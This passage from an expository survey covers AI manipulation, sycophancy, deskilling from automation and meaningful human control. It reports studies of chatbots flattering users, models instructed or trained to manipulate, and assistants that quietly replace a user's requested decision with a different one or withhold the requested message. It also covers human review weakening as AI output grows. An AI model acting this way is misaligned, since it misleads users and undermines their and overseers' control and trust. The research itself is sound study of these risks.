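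Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure manipulation separately from persuasion. They asked 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India to make a decision about public policy, investments or health supplements. Some participants read cards that favored one side. Others talked with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal and, in one version, instructions to use manipulative tactics. In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of Gemini's replies contained a manipulative cue with those instructions, compared with 8.8 percent without them.

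On policy, both versions changed more minds than the cards did. The manipulative version gave more than three times as many manipulative replies as the other, but the two did not differ significantly in how many minds they changed. On health, the manipulative version reversed more opinions than either the other version or the cards. Evaluators who measure only manipulative replies or only changed minds can therefore misjudge the one they leave out.

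### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. It is the clearest case outside simulations of people approving of replies that may be bad for them.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 language models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. On posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of the cases where the forum had judged the writer to be at fault.

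In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who used a sycophantic version rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a 7-point scale than those who used a non-sycophantic one, and were about half a point less willing to make amends. Yet they rated the replies 9 percent better, trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report the same reduced willingness to repair conflicts in *Science*, based on three experiments with 2,405 people.

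A developer who trains on such ratings will reward sycophancy without wanting to change anyone. Users may also choose sycophancy themselves. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), most people given a choice picked the sycophantic chatbot because the conversation was easy and they felt understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Even so, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models on flattery and agreement and found no substantial trend toward more sycophancy over time.

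Sycophancy meets some of the four criteria more clearly than others. The incentive is strong, but it is doubtful that there is intent. Users can see the praise but may not realize that the chatbot would have praised almost anyone. The measured harm to each person is modest but could add up across many conversations.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans certain uses of AI, including two that concern manipulation. The first ban covers systems whose subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The second covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system materially distorts behavior in a way that causes, or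 is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Harm therefore matters most, and incentive plays no part. A company can break the law by distorting behavior even if it didn't aim to. But the word "purposefully" makes it debatable whether the law covers tactics that a system learned by itself, as the chatbots trained by Williams and colleagues did. Those chatbots also targeted gullible users, and gullibility is not on the law's list of vulnerabilities.

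Under the Act's preamble, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation. Article 5 also does not prohibit persuasion with accurate facts, and it probably does not cover most sycophancy or most feeds that gradually make tastes more predictable, since significant harm to a particular person would be hard to show. Akbulut and colleagues measure smaller effects, partly because minor harm to many individuals can be serious for a society. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, which has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework (Google DeepMind, 2026), but that framework is company policy rather than law.

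To enforce the first ban, a regulator also needs evidence of what a person would have decided without the system. The listener's taste in jazz raises the same problem of choosing a baseline. If a chatbot manipulates only 2 percent of its users, a regulator who tests it with typical users may find nothing to investigate.

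## Dependence: how people adapt to the system

An operator who moves from an acceleration control to a rate control stops supplying lead, because the machine no longer needs it. This kind of adaptation made operators predictable. It may also make people dependent on a system, meaning that they do worse without it than before they adopted it, or cannot readily stop using it. The argument has four steps:

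1. People supply what the machine lacks.
2. When the machine supplies more, they supply less.
3. They no longer practice what they no longer supply.
4. Without practice, a skill fades or never forms.

Engineers measured steps 1 and 2 in tracking tasks. For example, when a quickened display showed operators the effects of their movements early, their own lead almost disappeared. Steps 3 and 4 are inferences, because the crossover model describes practiced operators and has no term for how fast a skill fades. Step 3 does not hold if people keep practicing elsewhere, as an airline pilot does by flying gliders on weekends. Step 4 depends on the skill and on how long the person goes without using it.

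### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation changes the operator's job in a chemical plant, a power station or a cockpit. Designers often regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove them from the system, but the designers' own mistakes can be a major source of trouble. Designers also leave the operator whatever tasks they could not work out how to automate, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

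Taking over from an automated system requires manual skill, and more of it than usual, because operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong. An experienced operator can move a plant's output smoothly to a new level with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge writes that physical skills deteriorate without use, especially "the refinements of gain and timing." In the crossover model, gain and delay determine whether a loop is stable. A formerly skilled operator who has spent years watching a screen may therefore set the plant swinging, and then be unable to tell whether the swings come from the original fault or from their own corrections.

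Operators also need to know what the plant is doing. Bainbridge reports that manual operators would come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this. General knowledge of the plant fades as well, because people remember best what they use often and learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge mentions a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

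Monitoring an automatic system is also hard. Laboratory studies found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. An alarm can alert operators to a problem, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. Making operators write down the readings doesn't ensure they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a pipe slowly clogs, the controller opens the valve further, and the flow looks normal until the valve is fully open.

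Checking the computer's decisions is harder still. Engineers install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so the operator cannot check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable, even though the engineers may have chosen the computer because human judgment was not good enough for the task.

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practice on a simulator if they couldn't. Simulators cannot reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies. Automatic systems should also fail in ways that operators can easily notice. The most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely get to practice.

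Operators sometimes found their own remedy. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where night-shift operators switched the process to manual control unless a manager was there.

The paper is a review and an argument, not an experiment. Its claims about attention and inexperienced operators rest on studies Bainbridge cites, while its concern about later generations was a forecast.

### From steering to supervising

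Engineers called the operator's new job *supervisory control*. An early report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), examined people who supervise partly autonomous undersea vehicles. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines supervisory control as a person setting the starting conditions for a computer, monitoring it and adjusting it from time to time, while the computer closes the control loop through its own sensors and actuators. In Tustin's diagram, the computer has taken the gunner's place and the person supplies the reference signal.

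Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, describes the supervisor's work as planning a task, teaching it to the computer, monitoring it, detecting failures, taking over when necessary and learning from the experience. None of this resembles compensatory tracking, in which a person acts continuously toward a goal someone else has set. Sheridan points out that earlier analysts took the system's goals as given, whereas part of the supervisor's job is to set them.

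Nine experts on supervisory control, including Sheridan, met in Florida in 1983 to discuss how to model it. They concluded that no single or simple model was appropriate. An engineer could calculate how much delay a pilot would tolerate, but not how long a supervisor would take to notice a failure or how well the supervisor would then handle it. The group also warned that supervisory control reduces manual work but remains vulnerable to errors in human decision-making.

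AI extends this arrangement to work such as programming and medical diagnosis. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) argues that AI continues automation and makes its problems worse. For instance, people find it harder to know when and why a heater will turn on when a neural network controls it. The paper lists loss of skill among these problems, but it proposes a framework and does not measure any loss.

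### Four kinds of dependence

In everyday use, "dependence" covers at least four situations, and each needs different evidence.

| Situation | What happens | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Useful reliance | A person does better with the system, and no worse without it than before | Performance with and without the system, including cases where the system is wrong |
| Loss of skill | A person does worse without the system than before, or never learns the skill | Unaided performance before and after, compared with people who did not use the system |
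| Emotional attachment | A person turns to the system for comfort or company and finds it painful to stop | Changes in mood and relationships when researchers vary how much people use it, or take it away |
| Lock-in | A person would prefer to stop but cannot afford to | What people lose when they try to leave, and whether an alternative still exists |

Useful reliance does not count as dependence under the definition used here. In a study by Wiles and colleagues, cited by Shen and Tamkin, AI helped consultants without technical training do data science. The consultants' new abilities disappeared when they lost access to the AI, which Wiles and colleagues compared to taking off an exoskeleton. The consultants had gained no lasting skill, but they still had the skills they started with.

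The situations can also occur separately. A company that has dismissed its bookkeepers is locked in to its accounting software even if every former bookkeeper can still balance the books. Someone who is attached to a chatbot may write as well as ever without it. A test for one kind of dependence can therefore miss the others.

### Colonoscopy without the AI

The best-known evidence that AI can reduce experts' skill comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer, and some now use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that began using such a system in late 2021. After that, the date of each examination determined whether the AI was on, so the same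 doctors worked with and without it.

The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before doctors began using the AI with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. Adjusted for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding one were 31 percent lower. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

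If the fall is real, a change in attention explains it better than disuse, because doctors do not usually lose an old skill in three months and these doctors still did almost half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues also suspect that doctors who are used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was helping.

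The fall may have other causes. The study did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, and it had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI. Poland suspended its screening program on 1 January 2022, which let the centers take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In comments published by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the extra workload might be responsible. Detection dropped from 37.5 to 22.4 percent among the five female doctors and from 25.2 to 22.4 percent among the 14 male doctors, and the smaller drop could be chance. Detection fell most at the centers that started with the highest rates, as would happen if part of their early success had been luck.

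After the AI was introduced, doctors using it found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, compared with 28.4 percent without it beforehand. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials overstated the benefit of AI because they compared it with unaided doctors whose performance had already declined. But detection rates with and without AI would also have fallen if adenomas had become rarer or harder to find in the second period.

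A later trial in Norway found no lasting loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), 13 doctors did 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table shows how often they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
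|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors improved by a statistically significant amount with AI. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were 7 percent lower afterward than before, with a plausible range from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher. These figures are not adjusted for differences between patients. A lasting drop of 31 percent, like the one in Poland, is outside that range.

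The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI entirely. The studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors found as many advanced adenomas as before, so they may have been missing mainly small growths, which the Norwegian study did not count. And the experienced Norwegian doctors gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it.

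The Norwegian trial has weaknesses of its own. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The inexperienced group also had almost a year and a half more practice by then, which could have hidden a loss of skill. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, also found no decline in unaided detection but has the same problem.

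*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. The Polish researchers, replying to letters about the study, described it as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to establish whether the effect is real.

### Learning a skill with AI help

The colonoscopists already had the skill that AI might weaken, but a beginner who uses AI may never acquire it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this for the AI company Anthropic in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*. They asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a programming library none of them had used. Half had a chatbot that could write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

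The programmers with AI scored about 50 percent on the quiz, and those without it scored about 65 percent. The difference was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percent of the total, although the paper gives 17 percent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. The programmers without AI had made more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how.

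The programmers without AI were only slightly slower, averaging about 25 minutes compared with 23 for those with AI, a difference that could be due to chance. However, four of the 26 programmers without AI ran out of time on the second task. Some of those with AI spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the chatbot.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. Twelve let the chatbot write or repair most of their code, and averaged about 33 percent on the quiz. The other twelve asked it for explanations or only about concepts, and averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people without AI. But the programmers chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for explanations may already have been more eager to learn. Anthropic notes in its summary that this part of the study does not establish cause and effect.

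The quiz came minutes after the tasks, so the experiment does not show whether the gap would last. The experiment also used a chatbot that responds only when asked. Shen and Tamkin expect more harm to learning from AI agents, which can write code without the programmer having to think about what to ask.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) tested people on logic puzzles without help, then let them request simulated AI help, and then tested them without it again. People asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. The first test is essential because the people who ask for help may be the ones who already find the puzzles hard.

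Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell how much people have learned. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, notes that two programmers can produce the same work with AI while only one is building skill. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming contest website that does not enforce limits on AI and checked which users qualified for supervised contests that ban it. The patterns are consistent with the supervised contests admitting people who add AI to their practice and excluding those who replace practice with it.

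*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) concludes that the data now being collected could not show whether AI is eroding learning at scale. Experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and companies' usage records, which cover millions of people, don't measure what anyone can do alone.

### Attachment to a chatbot

Emotional attachment is harder to measure than quiz performance, and researchers have to distinguish it from ordinary liking. The experiments on sycophancy found that people were more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them, but that doesn't show they would be unable to stop using it.

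In 2025 Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI published *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial with 981 people. They asked participants to use ChatGPT every day and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation, some personal. People who spent more time with the chatbot reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less contact with other people.

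The researchers did not assign how much time participants spent with the chatbot. Heavy use may make people lonely, lonely people may talk to chatbots more, or both. Every participant used a chatbot, so the trial could not compare them with people who had none. A stronger test would randomly limit some heavy users' time, or replace the chatbot with another activity, and then measure their mood and their contact with other people over several months. Even if this test found harm on average, more time with a chatbot would not be harmful for everyone, since it might be the best company available to someone who is housebound.

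### Learning a bias back from the machine

People can also adapt to an AI system by taking on its errors. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed people groups of 12 faces and asked whether the faces were on average more happy or more sad. People leaned slightly toward "sad," choosing it about 53 percent of the time. An algorithm trained on their answers chose it about 65 percent of the time.

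A small bias can grow this way because a system trained to match people's answers does best by giving the more likely answer whenever it is unsure. If 53 percent of people call an ambiguous group sad, a system that calls every such group sad will match their answers more often than one that calls 53 percent of the groups sad.

New participants then judged each group of faces before seeing the algorithm's answer. They began with almost no bias, but while working with the algorithm they chose "sad" about 56 percent of the time. Because they gave these judgments before seeing its answer, they were not merely deferring to it. People who saw other people's answers did not shift in this way. In another task, an accurate algorithm made people more accurate, so the effect depends on whether the algorithm is biased or accurate.

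If developers then train the next algorithm on the new answers, it starts from a larger bias. This is the performative prediction described in the previous sections, except that people change how they see the faces as well as what they choose. Learned bias also complicates tests for loss of skill. Someone who has learned a system's bias may answer quickly and confidently without the system and agree with everyone else who used it, so a test has to compare their answers with the truth.

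### When giving up a skill is worth it

A common reply is that people have always handed skills over to tools. Few people can do long division as well as their grandparents could, but calculators more than make up for the loss. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) make this case in a letter that discusses the Polish colonoscopy study and has the same title. They call the process "skill reallocation." If AI reliably points out polyps, doctors can pay more attention to examining the whole bowel and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

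How often the tool is available matters a great deal. Suppose a person succeeded at a rate *s*₀ before the tool, and now succeeds at a rate *a* with it and *s*₁ without it. If the tool is available for a share *p* of cases, the average rate is

*p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *s*₁

and this is higher than *s*₀ when

*p* > (*s*₀ − *s*₁) / (*a* − *s*₁)

This calculation takes the Polish fall in detection from 28.4 to 22.4 percent at face value. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomized trials in which AI raised detection by 8.1 percentage points. If AI adds 8.1 points to the doctors' original rate, *a* is 36.5 percent, and overall detection exceeds the original rate once AI is available in more than about 43 percent of examinations. If AI adds 8.1 points to the reduced rate instead, *a* is 30.5 percent and the threshold rises to 74 percent. The Polish doctors actually achieved 25.3 percent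 using AI, and with that value overall detection stays below the original rate however often AI is available.

The calculation treats every case as equally important and assumes that the tool is missing at random. This is reasonable for a calculator with a flat battery but wrong for an autopilot that hands over control in a storm, when the pilot most needs the skill. Van de Sande and colleagues list autopilots with calculators among the tools that people have come to trust, but the Polish researchers reply that heavy automation has weakened pilots' manual skills.

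Calculators also rarely give wrong answers, and anyone with a rough sense of numbers can catch a typing mistake. Programmers need to understand code to find the errors in what an AI system has written, and Shen and Tamkin's AI users fell furthest behind on that skill. In such work, people still need the old skill while they use the tool.

The reply therefore holds when the tool is almost always available, its failures are obvious, and people can check its work without the skill they have given up. It may also hold when people keep practicing. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and track doctors' results separately with and without it, much as Bainbridge advised plant managers to let operators run the process by hand. But practice can only maintain a skill people have already learned, so beginners may need to do more of the work themselves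 before they hand it over.

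## Meaningful human control over a system that can predict its user

People who hand work to an AI system often keep the right to approve the result. A programmer accepts or rejects code that an AI agent wrote, and a manager signs a letter that a chatbot drafted. If the system can predict and influence what the person approves, the approval may show very little about whether the person is in charge.

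*Meaningful human control* is the condition that a system's behavior responds to human reasons and traces back to a person who understands it. The term comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, in which many governments agreed that people should keep control of decisions to use lethal force. They could agree easily because nobody had defined that control precisely. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for it.

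### Tracking and tracing

The first condition, *tracking*, requires the system to respond to the human reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on, so that it would act differently if those reasons or facts were different. A system can give correct results without doing this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies. Most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and the classifier had learned to look for snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

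The second condition, *tracing*, requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its weaknesses but think the commanders are responsible, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody is in control, even though everyone has acted in good faith, because no one person understands both things.

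Neither condition requires a person to approve each step. Some scholars think a weapon stays under control only if an operator decides on each attack shortly before it happens. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think people can also exercise control from a distance and in advance. For example, a city can give self-driving cars their own lanes if the cars cannot deal safely with cyclists.

Requiring a person to approve each step is not sufficient for meaningful control either, because an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on takes part in the attacks but does not control them.

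Human control also does not guarantee that a system is good. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack controls it, which is why the commander is guilty.

### Whose control

The two conditions leave open whose reasons count. The reasons have to be human and relevant, and deciding which ones are relevant is a moral question. Suppose a video feed keeps people watching, as its company intends, and the company's engineers understand how it does this and accept responsibility for it. If the company's reasons are the relevant ones, the feed is under meaningful human control, even though its viewers have no control over it.

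Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, start from the person instead of the system. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This takes four things:

- The person can set goals and change them.
- The person has a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and doing it.
- The person has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Chin and colleagues use the cybernetic term *requisite variety* for this.
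- The parts of any system the person uses work toward the same goal.

The first item is the one that tracking experiments left out, because the experimenter assigned the goal.

On this definition, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. A voter whose feed shows a biased sample of the news has a fault in sensing. A court that receives more fabricated evidence than it can examine lacks capacity. People can also lose control at one level and keep it at another, as when someone lets a navigation app choose every turn but still chooses the destination.

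The definition is so broad that an earthquake that stops a company's trucks also counts as a loss of control. Knowing that people have lost control is therefore not enough to identify the cause. But the definition does apply to the viewers of the feed, and the two conditions for meaningful human control can fail to capture their position.

### The erosion argument

The worry about approval can be set out in four steps:

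1. Approval gives a person control over a system only if the person's decision is an independent check on it.
2. A system that can predict and shape the person's decisions can obtain approval for whatever its objective favors.
3. A decision obtained in this way is not an independent check.
4. Approval alone therefore does not show that the person is in control.

A reviewer's independence depends on whether they would have refused a proposal that was bad by their own standards. This is the tracking condition, applied to the reviewer. An independent reviewer can still be predictable. An inspector who rejects every faulty part is completely predictable to anyone who knows which parts are faulty, and no inspector could do better. An independent reviewer can also be influenced, since reviewers have to learn about a proposal from somewhere, often from the system itself.

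Suppose a system makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are good and 20 are bad. A reviewer approves 95 percent of the good ones and 20 percent of the bad ones, which makes 76 + 4 = 80 approvals, and 95 percent of the approved proposals are good. The system then learns to present bad proposals so well that the reviewer approves them as often as good ones. Now there are 76 + 19 = 95 approvals, and only 80 percent of them are good, the same share as before anyone reviewed them. In general,

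odds that an approved proposal is good = odds before review · (approval rate for good proposals / approval rate for bad proposals)

The odds rise from 4:1 to 19:1 in the first case and stay at 4:1 in the second. The reviewer's approval rate has meanwhile risen from 80 to 95 percent, which a manager could easily take as a sign that the system has improved.

The calculation also shows that the third premise fails when the system wins approval with accurate evidence that it could not have produced for a bad proposal, because the reviewer is then still an independent check. The premise holds for influence that works just as well for bad proposals, which includes much of what people call manipulation.

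The first premise covers only control through approval. A bank can also limit how much money its software can transfer, so that a careless approval does little damage.

The second premise is too strong. Even an adversary trained to steer people sometimes failed, and advice cannot move a judge to a decision that the judge would not consider. But the conclusion requires only that the system can get bad proposals approved noticeably more often than an honest presentation would, not that it can get anything approved.

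### Approving a different decision

*When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) tested what people approve when an assistant quietly changes their decision. In an investment exercise, 360 people worked with an AI assistant whose replies Yang had written in advance. With the assistant, they first wrote a letter urging others to back a start-up. When the lead investor withdrew $6,000, the participants chose to pull out too and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter.

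For some participants, the assistant wrote this letter. For others, it wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, in line with their earlier enthusiasm, without mentioning the difference. Other versions objected openly or asked permission to give a view first. The table shows four of the six versions.

| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent the suspension letter | Sent nothing |
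|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the letter as asked | 88.3% | – | 11.7% |
| Asked whether to give its view first | 60.7% | – | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted at first | 59.6% | – | 40.4% |
| Substituted a suspension letter | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

People noticed when the assistant openly resisted, and every letter they sent after that carried out their instruction. They hardly noticed the substitution, rating how much the assistant had questioned their decision at 2.57 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.52 among people whose assistant had done as they asked.

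The figure of 75 percent overstates how many people the assistant misled. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterward that they wanted to suspend. Some may have read the letter and preferred it, since 43 percent of the people who received the correct letter also ended up favoring suspension. Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, so it is unclear whether they came to prefer suspension before or after sending it. The other 11 still said they wanted to cancel. They made up 18 percent of the whole group, which is a safer estimate of how many were misled. Participants could not edit the letter themselves, and the investment was fictional.

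This assistant made no predictions about its users and used the same substitution on all of them. The experiment therefore supports the erosion argument's conclusion without relying on its premise about prediction. A system may be able to get approval that means little without a model of the user.

Real language models sometimes make such substitutions without being told to. Yang had six models talk with a simulated founder about taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses carried out the decision. In 36, the email merely paused or delayed the plan, and in 45 the model withheld the email. The earlier conversation probably matters a great deal, because in another scenario, about whether to rehire an employee, five of the models wrote all 130 requested messages when there was no conversation beforehand.

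### Rates in real conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for loss of control in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, or their value judgments or actions do not fit their own values. A language model rated each relevant conversation for its potential to disempower the user in these ways.

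Severe potential to distort someone's beliefs appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential to distort value judgments and severe potential to distort actions were both rarer, but each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one of these distortions, compared with under 1 percent of those on software development, which accounted for roughly 40 percent of use.

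Signs that the harm had happened were less common. A user appeared to have adopted a distorted belief in 0.048 percent of conversations (about 1 in 2,100). A user had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent (about 1 in 5,600). Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude wrote, then told Claude "it wasn't me."

These two figures are probably too low, because they count only harm that shows up in the same conversation. They are also rates per conversation, so the share of people affected could be higher. More than 95 percent of the ratings fell within one level of a human rater's, but the scale has only four levels, so the ratings are approximate. Other companies' chatbots may differ.

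In most of these conversations, users asked Claude who was right in a quarrel or what to write, and accepted the answer without resistance. Sharma and colleagues do not count this as disempowering in itself. For example, someone who asks Claude to draft a polite refusal and likes the result has lost nothing.

Their best evidence for the erosion argument comes from users' ratings. In a separate sample of rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than average. So did those in which users had actually adopted distorted beliefs. Conversations in which users had acted against their values got a thumbs-up less often than average, often because the users regretted what they had done. The ratings therefore reflected only the harm that users noticed, which did not include the distortion of their own beliefs.

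### Predictable and still in command

Predicting what a person will do does not by itself reduce their control over it. If your friends can predict that you will refuse a bribe, the refusal is still your own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on *compatibilism*, the view that people can be responsible for actions that have causes. They adapt John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory that a person controls an action if it comes from a way of deciding that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Someone else can accurately predict the action without affecting either condition.

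Engineers could often calculate a pilot's gain and delay before anyone had flown the aircraft, but the pilot still decided where to go. The crossover model worked because pilots corrected errors consistently, so their predictability came from their control over the aircraft. Engineers then used the models to fit aircraft to pilots and asked pilots to judge the results, counting any difficulty a pilot had against the aircraft.

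This convincingly answers the view that being modeled is already a loss of control. It does not make approval better evidence, because the second premise is about systems that also shape decisions. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, a decision that results from psychological manipulation or subliminal persuasion is not the person's own, even if the person reasons well from there.

Pilots were also in a better position than many users of AI. The engineers' models helped pilots do their task, and although manufacturers wanted good ratings, an aircraft could not learn during a flight what would please the pilot. A chatbot trained on users' approval can learn this from millions of conversations.

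### Rating the system instead of the user

Test pilots rate aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. The pilot flies a specified task and then answers up to three questions:

- Is the aircraft controllable? If not, it scores 10.
- Can the pilot perform adequately with a tolerable workload? If not, it scores 7 to 9.
- Is it satisfactory without improvement? If not, it scores 4 to 6, and otherwise 1 to 3.

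The score applies to an aircraft in a particular task, so the same aircraft might get a 2 for cruising and a 7 for landing. McRuer and Krendel remark that pilots "toil, and spin, and talk," and that for many systems the talk matters most.

Engineers also measured how much capacity a task left over. McRuer and Krendel define the *workload margin* as the ability to take on additional tasks, expected or not. The experiment in which pilots controlled a second, unstable machine alongside the main one gives it a number:

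spare capacity = instability the pilot can handle during the main task / instability the pilot can handle with full attention

The limit with full attention was about 5 radians per second. A pilot who could handle 2 during the main task had 40 percent of capacity to spare, and one who could handle none had no capacity left for a surprise. The method was hard to carry out and to apply to other tasks, so McRuer and Krendel suggested using a few fixed levels of difficulty for the second task instead.

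Developers could test the review of AI output in much the same way. They would decide what share of errors reviewers have to catch, plant known errors in the output, and increase the pace until reviewers fall short. Reviewers who catch enough errors at up to 12 items a day have a small margin if their normal load is 10, but their approval is already unreliable if it is 20. As with an aircraft, a bad result would count against the system and the way the company uses it, rather than against the reviewers.

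The planted errors are essential because reviewers' own opinions are a weaker guide than the ratings of pilots, who can feel when an aircraft is hard to control. Yang's participants felt nothing unusual about the substituted letter. Checking may seem easy because the system is very good or because the person has stopped checking.

### When reviewers cannot keep up

Approval can lose its value even if nobody is steering the reviewer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its output with AI. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that become part of the product. By April 2026, output per developer was 2.09 times its earlier level, and AI had written about 90 percent of the changes.

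The number of changes grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People commented on about 39 percent of changes at the start and 21 percent at the end. A typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. For every 100 changes at the start, there were 310 at the end, and the number without a human comment rose from about 61 to about 245.

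Yet developers did not undo a larger share of the changes than before. They were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Human comments may rarely have caught important problems, automated review may now catch what they caught, or the harm may take longer to appear. He and his colleagues warn that their measures miss many defects, outages, and hard-to-maintain code. They conclude only that quality did not suddenly drop. Researchers could plant errors to test which explanation is right.

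The company may still satisfy the tracking condition, since the software apparently kept doing what its developers wanted. Tracing is more doubtful. It requires someone who understands what the system produces, and people looked at a shrinking share of that output. A reviewer can read carefully and then approve without comment, but a record of approvals does not show whether that happened.

He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, alongside targets for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may skip human review, and tracking the code that nobody has read. These steps would at least make the loss of oversight deliberate.

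### Remedies

A chatbot could show users what it has inferred about them and let them correct it. Researchers have built a dashboard that does this for LLaMa2Chat. Correction helps when the user model is wrong or out of date, as when a person changes their mind about an investment. Yang argues that a current instruction should take priority over an old profile, and that an assistant should point out any important departure from the instruction separately and ask for explicit approval. But fewer people in the experiment sent any letter when asked for approval, so Yang would save such interruptions for important decisions. Even a correct and fully visible profile can help a system manipulate someone, because users who see the profile still cannot see what the system uses it for.

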